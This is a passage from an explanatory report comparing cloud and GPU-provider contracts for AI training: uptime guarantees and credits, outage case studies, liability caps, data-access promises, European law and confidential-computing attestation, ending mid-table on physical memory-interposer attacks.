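| Target for one machine | 99.5% | 99.9% with premium disks | 99.9% for most types |
| Downtime | No external connectivity | No network traffic to or from the machine | No external connectivity, or no access to its persistent disk |
| Credit, as a share of that machine's monthly bill | 10% below 99.5%, 30% below 99%, 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 95%, 100% below 90% |
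| Deadline for a claim | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 60 days after the incident | 60 days after becoming eligible |
| Main exclusions | Causes outside AWS's reasonable control; the customer's own actions or equipment | The same, plus scheduled maintenance and slow performance | Causes outside Google's reasonable control; the customer's own software or hardware; usage limits |
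| The credit is the only remedy for | Unavailability, non-performance or other failure to provide the service | Any performance or availability issue | Failure to meet the uptime target |

Microsoft's *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services*, the web page where the company publishes these terms, lists a newer edition from September 2026.

All three companies also offer a 99.99% target, about four minutes of downtime a month, to customers who spread their machines over two or more availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. Training jobs rarely benefit from this target, because engineers normally keep the machines close together to speed up the gradient exchange. Even if a job spanned two zones, the providers would count downtime only when every machine in both zones lost its connection at once, so losing one zone would stop the job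 without breaching the target.

The three companies' definitions of downtime suit websites better than training. Google's is the most useful because it includes loss of disk access, and a machine that can't reach its disk can't load data or save checkpoints. But none of the three counts the loss of the fast network between GPU servers if the ordinary connection still works, so a job could stop because its servers can't exchange gradients while every server remains "available".

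### Why 99.5% per machine is not 99.5% for the job

Suppose a job needs 128 machines and has no spares. Each machine is up 99.5% of the time, and the outages are independent of one another. The chance that all 128 are up at a given moment is

0.995¹²⁸ ≈ 0.53

The job can therefore run only about 53% of the time. In a 720-hour month, it would stall for about 340 hours, even though each machine would be down for only 3.6 hours and AWS would meet its target for every machine.

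AWS automatically waives the charge for any hour in which a machine is down for more than six minutes. If the outages came in long stretches, the customer would save about 460 machine-hours of charges. But the stalled job would waste about 43,600 machine-hours, and the customer would pay for nearly all of them.

At 99.9% availability per machine, the chance that all 128 are up rises to 88%. But a job with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 eight-GPU servers would have all its machines up only 29% of the time.

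This is what the target allows, not a forecast. Assuming that outages are independent also increases the calculated loss. If all 128 machines shared a power supply and always failed together, the job would lose only 3.6 hours. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to restart and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint.

Spare machines help far more than a higher uptime guarantee would. At least 128 machines would be up 97% of the time with two spares and more than 99.9% of the time with four, which add about 3% to the rent.

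DigitalOcean (2025), a cloud company that rents out GPU machines, states that it measures its 99.5% uptime target for each server "rather than at the cluster level". It pays credits only when uptime falls below 99%, so a customer whose server has 99.2% uptime gets no credit even though the server missed the target.

### What a credit is worth to a stalled job

A service credit is a discount on future bills. Suppose one of the 128 machines is down for 10.8 hours in a 720-hour month, so its uptime is 98.5%. AWS would give the customer a credit of 30% of that machine's bill, worth about 215 machine-hours. If the job can't run on 127 machines, it loses 10.8 × 128, or about 1,380 machine-hours. AWS's credit would cover less than a sixth of that loss. Microsoft's 25% credit would be worth about 180 machine-hours, and Google's 10% credit about 72.

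The SLA bases the credit on the broken machine's bill, but the customer's loss depends on how many other machines are waiting for it. A job on 1,280 machines would lose ten times as much as one on 128 and receive the same credit. A customer with a spare machine could restart soon after the failure and still claim the full credit.

Even the 30% credit may be worth less than it appears, because AWS calculates it on the monthly bill and leaves out one-time payments, such as upfront payments for reserved machines. A customer who paid for a year in advance may have only a small monthly bill left, and so receive only a small credit.

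Apart from AWS's automatic waiver, customers have to request compensation. AWS requires the dates and times of each outage, the identifiers of the affected machines and supporting logs. Google also requires log files. Microsoft gives no credit for lost revenue or operating costs, such as those caused by a delayed product launch.

### How GPU specialists define downtime

Many specialist providers have copied the large clouds' approach. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) define downtime as the loss of external connectivity or disk access, as Google does. Customers have only ten days to claim credits, must send server logs, and can recover at most half of the month's bill. CoreWeave gives no credits for downtime caused by maintenance it announced in advance. It settles disputes using its own records, which the customer may audit. These are CoreWeave's public terms, and large customers often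 negotiate their own.

Short deadlines matter because specialists also have long outages. The outages.live tracking page *CoreWeave* (2026) counted eight incidents at the company in the 90 days to 26 November 2026, with a median duration of nearly 20 hours. Some affected storage or logging rather than the GPUs. On 26 November a cooling fault hit GPU servers in one hall of a data centre that had recovered from another cooling problem less than a week earlier.

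Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements* come closer to what a training customer needs. The GPU rental company lists both hardware failure and lost connections as causes of downtime. It counts downtime only from when the customer reports the fault until it provides a new machine. If a server fails at midnight and the customer notices at 8 a.m., the first eight hours don't count, so customers need their own monitoring to benefit. DigitalOcean also counts downtime from when the customer reports an outage, or from when the customer acknowledges a report from the company. Customers who don't report an outage in writing within 24 hours lose the credit.

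Nvidia (2025) measures something different on DGX Cloud, a service that rents out its own GPU systems. Alongside a 99% target for whether customers can log in, start jobs and reach their data, it promises 95% "capacity availability":

capacity availability = system-hours delivered ÷ system-hours committed

Nvidia's 95% target measures how much of the cluster the customer received, so it suits training better than a network test does. But 95% is low for a job that needs every machine. A customer with 128 systems could be missing six for the whole month and still have 95.3% of its capacity. Nvidia would have met the target, even if the job could not run on 122 systems. Nvidia also doesn't count capacity gaps shorter than an hour, maintenance (even unplanned), or losses from cyberattacks. The credit for an interruption equals its length, rounded up to a whole day, and the customer can use it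 only towards a future order.

The broadest definition is in SF Compute's *Service Level Agreement*. SF Compute runs a marketplace where suppliers sell GPU time, and these terms bind the suppliers. A supplier promises 100% availability. Downtime includes all or part of a server failing a published set of "working node" tests, not responding to monitoring, or not functioning correctly in some other way. SF Compute decides whether this has happened, and must be reasonable about it. The supplier refunds a share of each hour's market price:

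refund share = (servers down × average minutes down) ÷ (servers in the contract × 60)

The refund starts with the first minute of downtime. If one server out of 128 is down for a full hour, the refund is 1/128 of that hour's price, or about 0.8%. This covers the broken server but not the other 127, which may be idle while they wait for it. The refund goes to SF Compute, the marketplace, and these terms don't require it to pass the money on to the customer who rented the machines.

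Nvidia asks for more when it rents capacity from cloud companies, and its *Service Delivery SLAs* set out what they should be able to provide before it will do so. The requirements include 99.95% uptime for the software that manages a cluster, with financial penalties for falling short, and monitoring data within two minutes. Providers must also run Nvidia's test programs on at least 512 GPUs and come within 5% of Nvidia's target. These tests measure performance, so they would expose a slow or badly configured cluster, but a GPU that occasionally returns a wrong number could pass.

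### Failures that leave the machine reachable

If one of the eight GPUs in a server stops working while the server still answers over the network, a training job can't use the server properly. AWS, Microsoft, Google, DigitalOcean and CoreWeave would all still count the server as available under their published definitions. Microsoft explicitly excludes degraded performance that doesn't make the service unavailable. AWS reserves the right to give credits for problems outside its uptime formula, but doesn't promise to.

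A Voltage Park customer has a better case, because the company names hardware failure as a cause of downtime. But the company also asks for logs or monitoring data "showing loss of connectivity", and this server never lost its connection. Nvidia doesn't state whether a system with seven working GPUs counts as delivered. Only SF Compute's terms clearly cover the fault, because they include the failure of part of a server.

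If a GPU computes wrongly, its server still stays connected, so there is no downtime under the definitions used by AWS, Microsoft and Google. SF Compute's wording, "not correctly functioning", would cover the fault, but someone has to find it first and show when it began.

Even then, the refund would be small compared with the loss. Suppose a faulty GPU corrupts the shared weights in a 128-machine training run and the engineers find out three days later. If they have to return to a checkpoint from before the fault, they lose 72 × 128, or about 9,200 machine-hours. The refund for one bad server over those three days would cover 72 machine-hours.

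The exclusive-remedy clauses could make this worse. AWS makes credits the only remedy for "any unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide its machines, unless the rest of the agreement says otherwise. AWS could argue that a GPU that multiplies incorrectly counts as non-performance, which would limit the customer to a credit that the uptime formula never awards. Microsoft could make the same argument, since its clause covers "any performance or availability issues". Google's and CoreWeave's clauses cover only a failure to meet the uptime target, so a customer who gets wrong results can still rely on the rest of the contract, although warranties and liability caps may limit what it can recover there. It is uncertain how a court would read AWS's and Microsoft's clauses.

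If an employee copies a customer's weights, the uptime figures don't change. SF Compute's broad definition doesn't cover this either, because the server is working correctly.

Nvidia comes closest to covering security. It classes a "material security issue" that it has confirmed as critical, and aims to resolve critical problems within 24 hours. It says it may not always meet this target, and offers no credit when it misses. The rules on who may access customer data are elsewhere in the contract.

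### What customers could claim after an outage

The AWS outage of May 2026 shows how these terms work when machines go down. Overheating in one data centre in northern Virginia cut power to some of its servers. Problems began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time on 7 May, according to IsDown (2026), which republishes providers' status notices. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that most machines had recovered after 21 hours and 30 minutes.

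May has 744 hours, so a machine that was down for 21.5 hours that month had an uptime of 97.1%. If it ran for the rest of the month, AWS's 30% credit would be worth about 217 machine-hours. AWS would also waive the charge for the hours the machine was down. The customer had until the end of July to claim the credit.

For a training job, the value of the credit depends on how many of its machines lost power. A 128-machine job stopped for 21.5 hours loses about 2,750 machine-hours. If only one machine failed, the credit would cover 8% of that loss. If all 128 failed, the credits would total about 27,700 machine-hours, ten times the loss. The customer would break even at 13 failed machines. The credits therefore exceed the loss after a large shared outage but cover little of it after the single failures that interrupt training jobs most often.

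Some customers could have claimed a larger credit. Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026), a notice from a database company that runs on AWS, reported that AWS marked the incident resolved about 30 hours after it began, with a small number of machines still impaired. Any machine that stayed down for more than 37.2 hours fell below 95% uptime, which entitles the customer to a credit for the whole month.

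ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reported that the outage also disrupted access to disks. A machine that kept its power and connection but lost access to its disk would count as down under Google's definition but available under AWS's. SageMaker, an AWS managed service that customers can use for training, was still affected when ITPro published the article. AWS's compute SLA doesn't cover SageMaker because the SLA applies only to EC2, the service that rents out individual machines.

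An even larger AWS outage hit the same region in October 2025, but owners of running machines could claim nothing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a fault in the company's internal address system stopped many services from working. Machines that were already running "remained healthy", but for about 14 hours customers had trouble starting new ones. A training job that needed an extra or replacement machine during that time might not have got one, and AWS's definition of downtime doesn't include failed attempts to start a machine.

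The exclusions also cover causes outside the provider's control. Providers are responsible for cooling their own buildings, so AWS would find it hard to use that exclusion for the Virginia outage. Google's London outage in October 2026 is less clear. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a fault in an outside power cable cut the supply, and that Google's own misconfigured control system then contributed to the failure. Google could blame the cable, but a customer could reply that the control system was also at fault. The outage lasted about six hours, so a successful claim for a single machine would earn a 10% credit.

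War is a much clearer case of an event outside a provider's control. In March 2026, drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS's SLA excludes events outside its reasonable control, so the company owed no credits. It still waived all of March's charges in the UAE region, according to an email quoted on longform.social.

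The waiver could not replace lost files. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS later told customers it couldn't restore data held only in one of the damaged UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. A customer who had kept every checkpoint in one of those places would have to restart training from the beginning.

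## What the rest of the contract says about security, access and errors

A service-level agreement is usually a short document attached to a longer contract that covers who has to secure what, when the provider may look at the customer's data, and how much either side owes if something goes wrong. At the largest cloud providers, the contract consists of a general customer agreement, terms for particular services and an addendum on processing personal data. Providers accept fairly firm limits on what they may do with a customer's data, but promise very little about whether the results will be correct.

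### Who has to secure what

Under the "shared responsibility" model, the provider secures the layers it operates and the customer secures whatever it puts on top of them. In the *Customer Agreement*, last updated in June, AWS (2026) requires customers to configure the services properly, protect their accounts and back up their content, and suggests that they use encryption. Customers are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement.

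If an intruder gets a customer's cloud password from a careless supplier and copies a checkpoint, the loss falls on the customer because nothing in AWS's layers failed. If another tenant breaks out of its virtual machine and copies the checkpoint, the failure is in a layer that AWS runs. The customer would still have to show that AWS broke a promise, which is harder than showing where the failure happened.

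Faulty chips don't fit this division well, because the customer often has to find the problem in a layer it doesn't control.

### What AWS promises and what it disclaims

AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content against accidental or unlawful loss, access or disclosure. A theft does not in itself break this promise. The customer would have to show that AWS's precautions were unreasonable, and most of the evidence would be in AWS's records. The promise also does not mention alteration. It would normally still cover an intruder who changed a checkpoint, because the intruder would have to gain access to it first, but a GPU that corrupts the weights involves no unlawful access.

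AWS provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that they will be free of errors, or that content will be "secure or not otherwise lost or altered". A customer whose job ran for three days on a faulty GPU therefore has no warranty of correct results.

AWS also limits what a customer can recover if it proves a breach. It excludes lost profits, indirect damages and "the value of your content", which would include the value of stolen weights. It caps any other damages at the fees the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it.

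Both parts of that formula can lower the cap. Suppose a customer spends $43 million in a year on GPUs and $200,000 on storage, and a thief copies the weights from storage because of a failure by AWS. AWS could argue that the cap is $200,000 because storage was the service at fault. If the thief had copied the training data in the first week, before the customer had paid a bill, the cap might be close to zero.

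The liability cap does not apply where the law forbids one, and many legal systems refuse to enforce such limits for deliberate harm. For customers in the EU, AWS states that its disclaimers and caps don't limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer who could prove that AWS itself had planted a backdoor would therefore have a much stronger claim than one with a faulty chip. It's less clear what would happen if a single employee planted one for private gain, because AWS could argue that the misconduct was the employee's and not the company's.

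Customers who contract with AWS's US company must take most disputes to individual arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions are rarely public, which is one reason it is unclear how these clauses apply to a corrupted training job. AWS can also change the agreement at any time by posting a new version, but it gives at least 90 days' notice before making a service-level agreement worse.

### What AWS may do with the data

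The limits on access are firmer. AWS agrees not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also agrees not to move the content out of the regions the customer chose, except to comply with the law or such an order.

AWS also builds its own AI models, and its *Customer Agreement* reserves its right to compete with its customers. In its *Service Terms*, AWS (2026) promises not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer. The promise also covers usage data that identifies the customer's account, such as how many GPU-hours it used. AWS may still improve its services using information about how customers use them. A breach would be very hard for a customer to detect, because an employee who had seen the customer's training settings could use them without copying a file.

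Names of resources, tags and access rules fall outside AWS's definition of content, and AWS advises against putting confidential information in them. A customer who names a storage folder after an unannounced product therefore gives that name less protection than the files inside.

AWS may use what customers send to some of its ready-made AI services to improve those services, unless the customer opts out. These services include Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Amazon Translate. AWS may also use any of this material that isn't personal data to develop its other machine learning technology, and may store it outside the customer's chosen region. These terms don't cover GPU rental, but a company that uses Transcribe to turn its recordings into training text could permit this use without noticing. A company can opt out for all its accounts with one setting.

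AWS makes a separate promise to customers who adapt an existing model through Amazon Bedrock, a managed service. They have exclusive use of the adapted model, the original model's developer can't access it, and AWS may access it only to run the service or comply with the law.

The strongest clause, near the end of the *Service Terms*, covers the Nitro System, AWS's current server design. AWS states that its staff have "no technical means" to read, copy or change a customer's content on these machines or on encrypted disks attached to them. In Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS explains that it put this in the contract because the controls are fundamental to the design. NCC Group, a security consultancy, had reviewed the design claims beforehand.

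Putting the claim in the contract gives it legal weight it would lack on a marketing page. The *Service Terms* take priority over the *Customer Agreement* when the two conflict, so a customer could argue that the Nitro clause overrides the general security disclaimer. The cap on damages would probably still apply.

The Nitro clause covers rented machines and their encrypted disks, but not AWS's separate file storage service, where customers often keep checkpoints. For customer data in general, AWS says it prohibits remote access by its staff and designs its systems to prevent it, unless the customer requests access or AWS needs it to comply with the law or prevent fraud and abuse. These exceptions could allow access that the Nitro clause forbids.

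### Microsoft and Google

Google Cloud's and Microsoft's terms are broadly similar to AWS's, but some of the differences matter for training. Law Insider, a site that collects contract clauses, quotes Microsoft's warranty and cap.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on results | None; services are "as is" | The service will meet its service-level agreement | None beyond the agreement's express terms |
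| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees for the services that gave rise to the liability | For subscriptions, 12 months' fees for the product | 12 months' fees for its cloud services |
| Use of customer data | To maintain or provide the services, or comply with the law | As its data protection addendum allows | As its data processing addendum allows |

Microsoft's warranty sounds stronger than AWS's, but if Microsoft breaks it, the customer gets only the remedies in the service-level agreement. A GPU that stays connected but returns wrong numbers meets the uptime target, so it may not breach the warranty either.

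Google's liability cap appears to be based on everything the customer paid for Google's cloud platform, so in the earlier example it would be about $43 million rather than $200,000. Google also accepts unlimited liability for infringing the customer's intellectual property, which it defines to include trade secrets. If Google copied a customer's secret weights to build its own model, the customer could argue that no cap applied. But if an outside intruder stole them, the intruder would be the infringer, and the cap would still limit Google's liability.

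Google reserves the right to review customer data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable use rules. Microsoft says its generative AI services won't use customer data to train foundation models (large general-purpose models) unless the customer gives documented instructions to do so.

Both companies also define security breaches more broadly than AWS's main security promise does. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a "data incident" includes a breach of Google's security that alters customer data. Microsoft also reports unauthorised modification, and notifies affected customers within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when Microsoft declares an incident, so they don't include time spent investigating a suspicion. According to The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*, Google promises notice "promptly and without undue delay", with no fixed number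 of hours. Neither definition covers a chip that miscalculates, because that isn't a breach of security.

Microsoft may also use other companies to process customer data. In May 2026 it reduced the advance notice it gives of an AI supplier's access from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A customer midway through a 90-day training run would have little time to object or move.

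The rules on dangerous uses could matter to the maker of driver-assistance systems. Google forbids customers to use its services where a failure would reasonably be expected to lead to death or injury. Microsoft allows such uses at the customer's own risk, but the customer must cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claims, without a cap, even if the claims allege that Microsoft was negligent. Both companies probably had live systems in mind, such as air traffic control, but a silent error in training could also make a car misread a stop sign. The manufacturer should therefore ask for written clarification before it starts training. A US hospital has a simpler task with Google, which accepts patient data covered by US health privacy law only if the hospital signs a separate agreement.

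### A negotiated contract: OpenAI and CoreWeave

Large customers can get better terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is a rare public example because CoreWeave filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It covers bare-metal servers, and the public copy omits some details.

CoreWeave agrees not to access, intercept, use, share or disclose the data in OpenAI's environment except to comply with the law. It may store and transfer the data to provide the service, but this clause does not include the exception in its public documentation for access "as needed for critical operations". Afterwards, it may keep only the data that the law requires it to keep. It may collect only operational statistics, such as uptime and error rates, and these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Standard terms rarely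 address the risk that a provider learns about a training run from its own monitoring.

CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change any technical specification in an order. It may replace equipment with something equivalent without consent, as long as the change doesn't harm performance, security or suitability. Replacing a broken GPU with the same model, for example, would not need consent. Whether a firmware update counts as a change depends on the specifications in the order forms, which are not part of the filing.

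OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to break in. It must take precautions against causing damage, give CoreWeave the results and generally keep them confidential. Any interruption from the tests does not count as downtime. The tests give OpenAI direct evidence about security, but it generally can't warn other customers about what it finds.

If a security incident occurs, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI without undue delay, preserve the evidence and cooperate in the investigation. The filing omits CoreWeave's exact deadline but shows that OpenAI has 72 hours to report incidents to CoreWeave. The definition of an incident covers information that someone has lost, disclosed or accessed without permission. Like AWS's promise, it doesn't mention alteration.

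Unlike AWS, CoreWeave warrants that it will comply with agreed security standards and that its services will perform in accordance with their documentation and the order forms. If a GPU multiplied incorrectly, OpenAI could argue that it wasn't performing as documented. CoreWeave could reply that it gives no general warranty of error-free service. It could also point out that the contract separately defines "hardware failure" as a fault, outside CoreWeave's reasonable control, that takes a server out of use or into repair. A GPU that keeps running with occasional errors doesn't clearly meet that definition. How much this matters depends on where the rest of the contract uses the definition.

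The liability clause has three levels:

- A general cap applies to most breaches.
- A separate cap applies if CoreWeave breaks the security standards or either company breaks the agreements on personal data.
- No cap applies to wilful misconduct, gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality.

The filing omits both amounts. The separate cap is presumably the higher one, since there would be little reason for it otherwise.

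A theft of OpenAI's weights could fall under more than one of these levels. If intruders got in because CoreWeave failed to install an update, CoreWeave could call this a breach of the security standards, for which liability is capped. OpenAI could call it a breach of confidentiality, for which liability is uncapped, because each company must also protect the other's confidential information from access by third parties. The difference could be worth billions of dollars, and the published text doesn't make clear which level would apply.

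The filing gives only the titles of six exhibits, including the service-level agreement, the maintenance policy and Exhibit E, which contains the security standards. It also omits the names of the subcontractors OpenAI approved. An order form takes priority over the rest of the contract, so it could change any of these terms.

### What audit reports show

Most customers can't test a provider's systems, so they rely on outside auditors. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls, such as how it grants and removes staff access. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification means an auditor found the company's processes met it.

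Google Cloud commits to maintaining both during the contract, along with other cloud security and privacy standards. The OpenAI agreement requires CoreWeave's safeguards to be at least as strict as industry standards for similar services, such as SOC 2 and ISO.

These reports are useful evidence about routine practices, such as whether a provider removes the accounts of employees who leave. But auditors check samples, and a report describes a past period. It may also leave out subcontractors, which matters if a GPU company rents its data centres from another company.

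SOC 2 has an optional category called "processing integrity", which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. A customer worried about faulty GPUs should check whether the provider's report includes it. Even then, the auditor would assess the provider's procedures for catching errors, not recompute the customer's training steps.

### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Under it, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that trains a model on patient notes is the controller, and its GPU provider is a processor.

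Microsoft (2026) attaches terms covering four articles of the law to its data protection addendum. Article 5 sets out general principles, including keeping data secure. Under Article 28, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, must bind its staff to confidentiality, needs permission to bring in other processors, and must allow audits. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. Article 33 requires the processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

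Under the GDPR, a patient harmed by a breach can also claim compensation directly from a processor that failed in its own duties, and the liability cap in the hospital's contract doesn't bind the patient.

The GDPR protects only personal data. Computer code, and weights trained on it, would rarely qualify. The GDPR treats unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data as a breach, so it would cover an intruder who changed patient notes in storage, but not a GPU that read the notes correctly and then calculated the wrong gradient.

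The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of the gap. AWS includes an addendum on the act for customers covered by it. The act requires cloud providers to make it easier to switch to a competitor. They must also take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, which can include weights and code, when this would conflict with European law. The act also restricts some unfair terms on data that one company imposes on another, including those that exclude liability for gross negligence. Neither law gives the customer a right to a correct training result.

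### Orders from governments

A valid legal order overrides every contract described here. The best known source of such orders, the US CLOUD Act of 2018, requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a warrant or similar order, wherever they store it. A US court can therefore order AWS to hand over checkpoints that a French company keeps in AWS's Paris region. AWS's promise not to move data out of the region has an exception for such orders.

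The contracts differ mainly in how much warning the customer gets of a legally required disclosure. AWS gives notice unless the law or the legal order forbids it. Google makes reasonable efforts to notify customers, but may stay silent if it decides that notice could obstruct an investigation or put someone in danger. CoreWeave must give OpenAI written notice before disclosing its data, act on legal advice and help OpenAI seek a court order protecting the information. No contract can override a court order forbidding the provider to tell the customer.

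If AWS's Nitro clause is accurate, AWS staff cannot comply with an order for the contents of a running machine's memory. The authorities could still ask the customer for the same data.

### Why providers cap their liability

Providers have good reasons for refusing to cover a customer's full losses. They rent the same GPU at the same price to a student training on public photographs and to a company with a billion-dollar model, and they usually don't know which is which. The customer knows what its data is worth and can decide how much to spend on encryption, backups or insurance.

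Suppose a training job costs $43 million, its weights are worth $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance that a failure by the provider will let someone steal them. The expected loss is $10 million. A provider that accepted full liability would have to raise the price by about 23% to cover it. Because the provider can't tell which customers have secrets to protect, it would have to charge some of the increase to those who don't.

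One flaw can also affect many customers at once. If the same bug exposed 100 customers' models, each worth $1 billion, full liability would come to $100 billion, which few providers could pay. With liability capped at $43 million per customer, the total would be $4.3 billion.

The weakness of this argument is that customers can't inspect or repair the layers where these failures happen. Only the provider can make those layers safer, and the cap reduces its reason to do so. In the same example, the provider's expected liability under the cap is $430,000. A security improvement that cost $1 million and halved the risk would save the customer $5 million on average, but save the provider only $215,000 in liability. Fear of losing business also gives the provider a reason to pay for the improvement, but a weaker one when customers never discover the failures.

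The OpenAI agreement is a compromise between these positions. CoreWeave keeps a cap on its liability for ordinary mistakes but accepts separate or unlimited liability for some failures of security and confidentiality. It could do this partly because it knew who the customer was and what was at stake. A smaller customer on standard terms could ask for the same structure, with a higher cap for security failures alone. The provider could charge that customer extra without raising the price for everyone else.

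## Keeping data hidden from the provider during training

A contract can entitle a customer to compensation after a leak, but the provider's staff may still be able to read the data. Customers can encrypt their stored files and keep the keys, which protects the data until training starts. Protecting it during training takes either special hardware (confidential computing) or mathematical methods that compute on data without revealing it. The hardware is already practical for jobs that fit on one server, but the mathematical methods are still far too slow for large models.

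### Keys that stay with the customer

Cloud storage usually encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key, which the provider holds by default. With customer-controlled keys, the master key stays in a system that the customer runs. The provider's storage must send that system a request before a job can open a file. The customer can refuse requests, or lock all the files at once by disabling the master key.

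CoreWeave announced a service of this kind in October 2026. Customers can keep their keys on their own equipment or with another cloud company. They can also approve each visit by CoreWeave's support staff, whose access ends when the work is finished.

These controls help against a stolen disk, a curious employee or a legal order for stored files, but not once a training job has opened the files in the rented server's memory.

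### How a protected training job works

Confidential computing hides data from the provider during training by running the job inside a trusted execution environment. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient notes using a rented server with eight GPUs. It has encrypted the notes, uploaded them, and kept the key.

The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The server's processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. A hypervisor could still swap one piece of encrypted memory for another, so AMD's processors also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

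The processor then produces an attestation report by hashing the software that the virtual machine started with, adding its own firmware versions, and signing the result. Each GPU also signs an attestation report, using a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacturing and that no software can read.

The hospital checks the reports before it sends anything secret. The signatures show that genuine chips produced the reports. The hashes must match the known hashes of approved software, called reference values. Nvidia runs a service that makes this comparison for GPU firmware. The hospital can calculate the reference value for its own software in advance, and changing even one byte of that software would change the hash.

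If everything matches, a key broker, which is a program the hospital runs outside the provider's cloud, releases the decryption key. The signed report can include the protected machine's public key, which lets the broker encrypt its reply so that only that machine can read it. If any value is wrong, the broker sends nothing, and the provider has only encrypted files. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same procedure for protecting a finished model.

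During training, the protected machine decrypts each batch of notes and encrypts it again before sending it to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces this path on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The software puts the encrypted batch in a staging area in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted, as are the gradients that the GPUs exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. The encryption adds a short code to each message so that the receiving chip can detect any change.

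Data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but the GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, and the hardware stops the host from reading it. The training program also has to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to the provider's storage.

### What attestation proves about the result

An attestation report shows that genuine hardware loaded the approved software. This helps with integrity as well as privacy. A provider can't secretly replace the training program with one that stops early, because the replacement would have a different hash. The host's software can't alter the gradients in protected memory either.

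Attestation doesn't verify a GPU's arithmetic. A GPU with a weak transistor has a valid signing key and the correct firmware, so it passes attestation but may still return wrong numbers. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at startup. The customer still needs to use checksums or repeat training steps to catch silent data corruption.

Availability is outside the guarantee too. The provider can refuse to start a protected machine or shut it down halfway through a job.

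A provider could also restart a job from an old encrypted checkpoint, such as last week's. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) points out that with SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, the platform can return an earlier version of stored data whose encryption is still valid. To prevent this, the training program can record the latest checkpoint's number somewhere the provider doesn't control, such as the key broker.

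Chiron was an early attempt to train models without showing the data to the provider. Hunt and colleagues ran the training inside SGX on ordinary processors. In their scenario, the provider supplied training code that the customer couldn't inspect, so a sandbox stopped the code from sending the data out. The provider could still skip the training or train a poor model. Hunt and colleagues assumed that customers would test the model on data they had held back, but this test would not reveal a backdoor.

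### What the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPUs. A flaw in their designs could expose the data, and anyone who obtained a signing key could produce convincing false reports. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys for the processors they sell, so a government could order either company to hand them over. Its author, who works at a company building a blockchain on trusted execution environments, calls this speculative.

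Attestation also relies on public-key signatures. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so customers can't yet tell whether the findings affect these signatures.

Some of the provider's own code may run inside the protected machine. The forum post compares the three largest clouds:

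- Google Cloud publishes the firmware that starts its protected machines, but not the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine loaded Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.
- Azure puts a layer of Microsoft's software underneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the source code, but customers can't confirm that the running copy matches it.
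- AWS signs the attestation for its Nitro system itself, so the customer has to trust AWS.

The host can also pass code to the protected machine while it starts. Every virtual machine receives tables that describe its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the machine's operating system runs. An attack called BadAML used such programs to read and change protected memory. According to the post, Google doesn't publish signed reference values for these tables, so a customer can't easily check them.

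The customer's own software is also a risk. Nvidia says its design doesn't cover flaws in the application. A malicious library inside the protected machine has the same access to the patient notes as the training program. It could also hide some of them in the least significant bits of the model's weights, as Song and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

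In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | Under $1,000 | Stole a key for signing Intel attestation reports |
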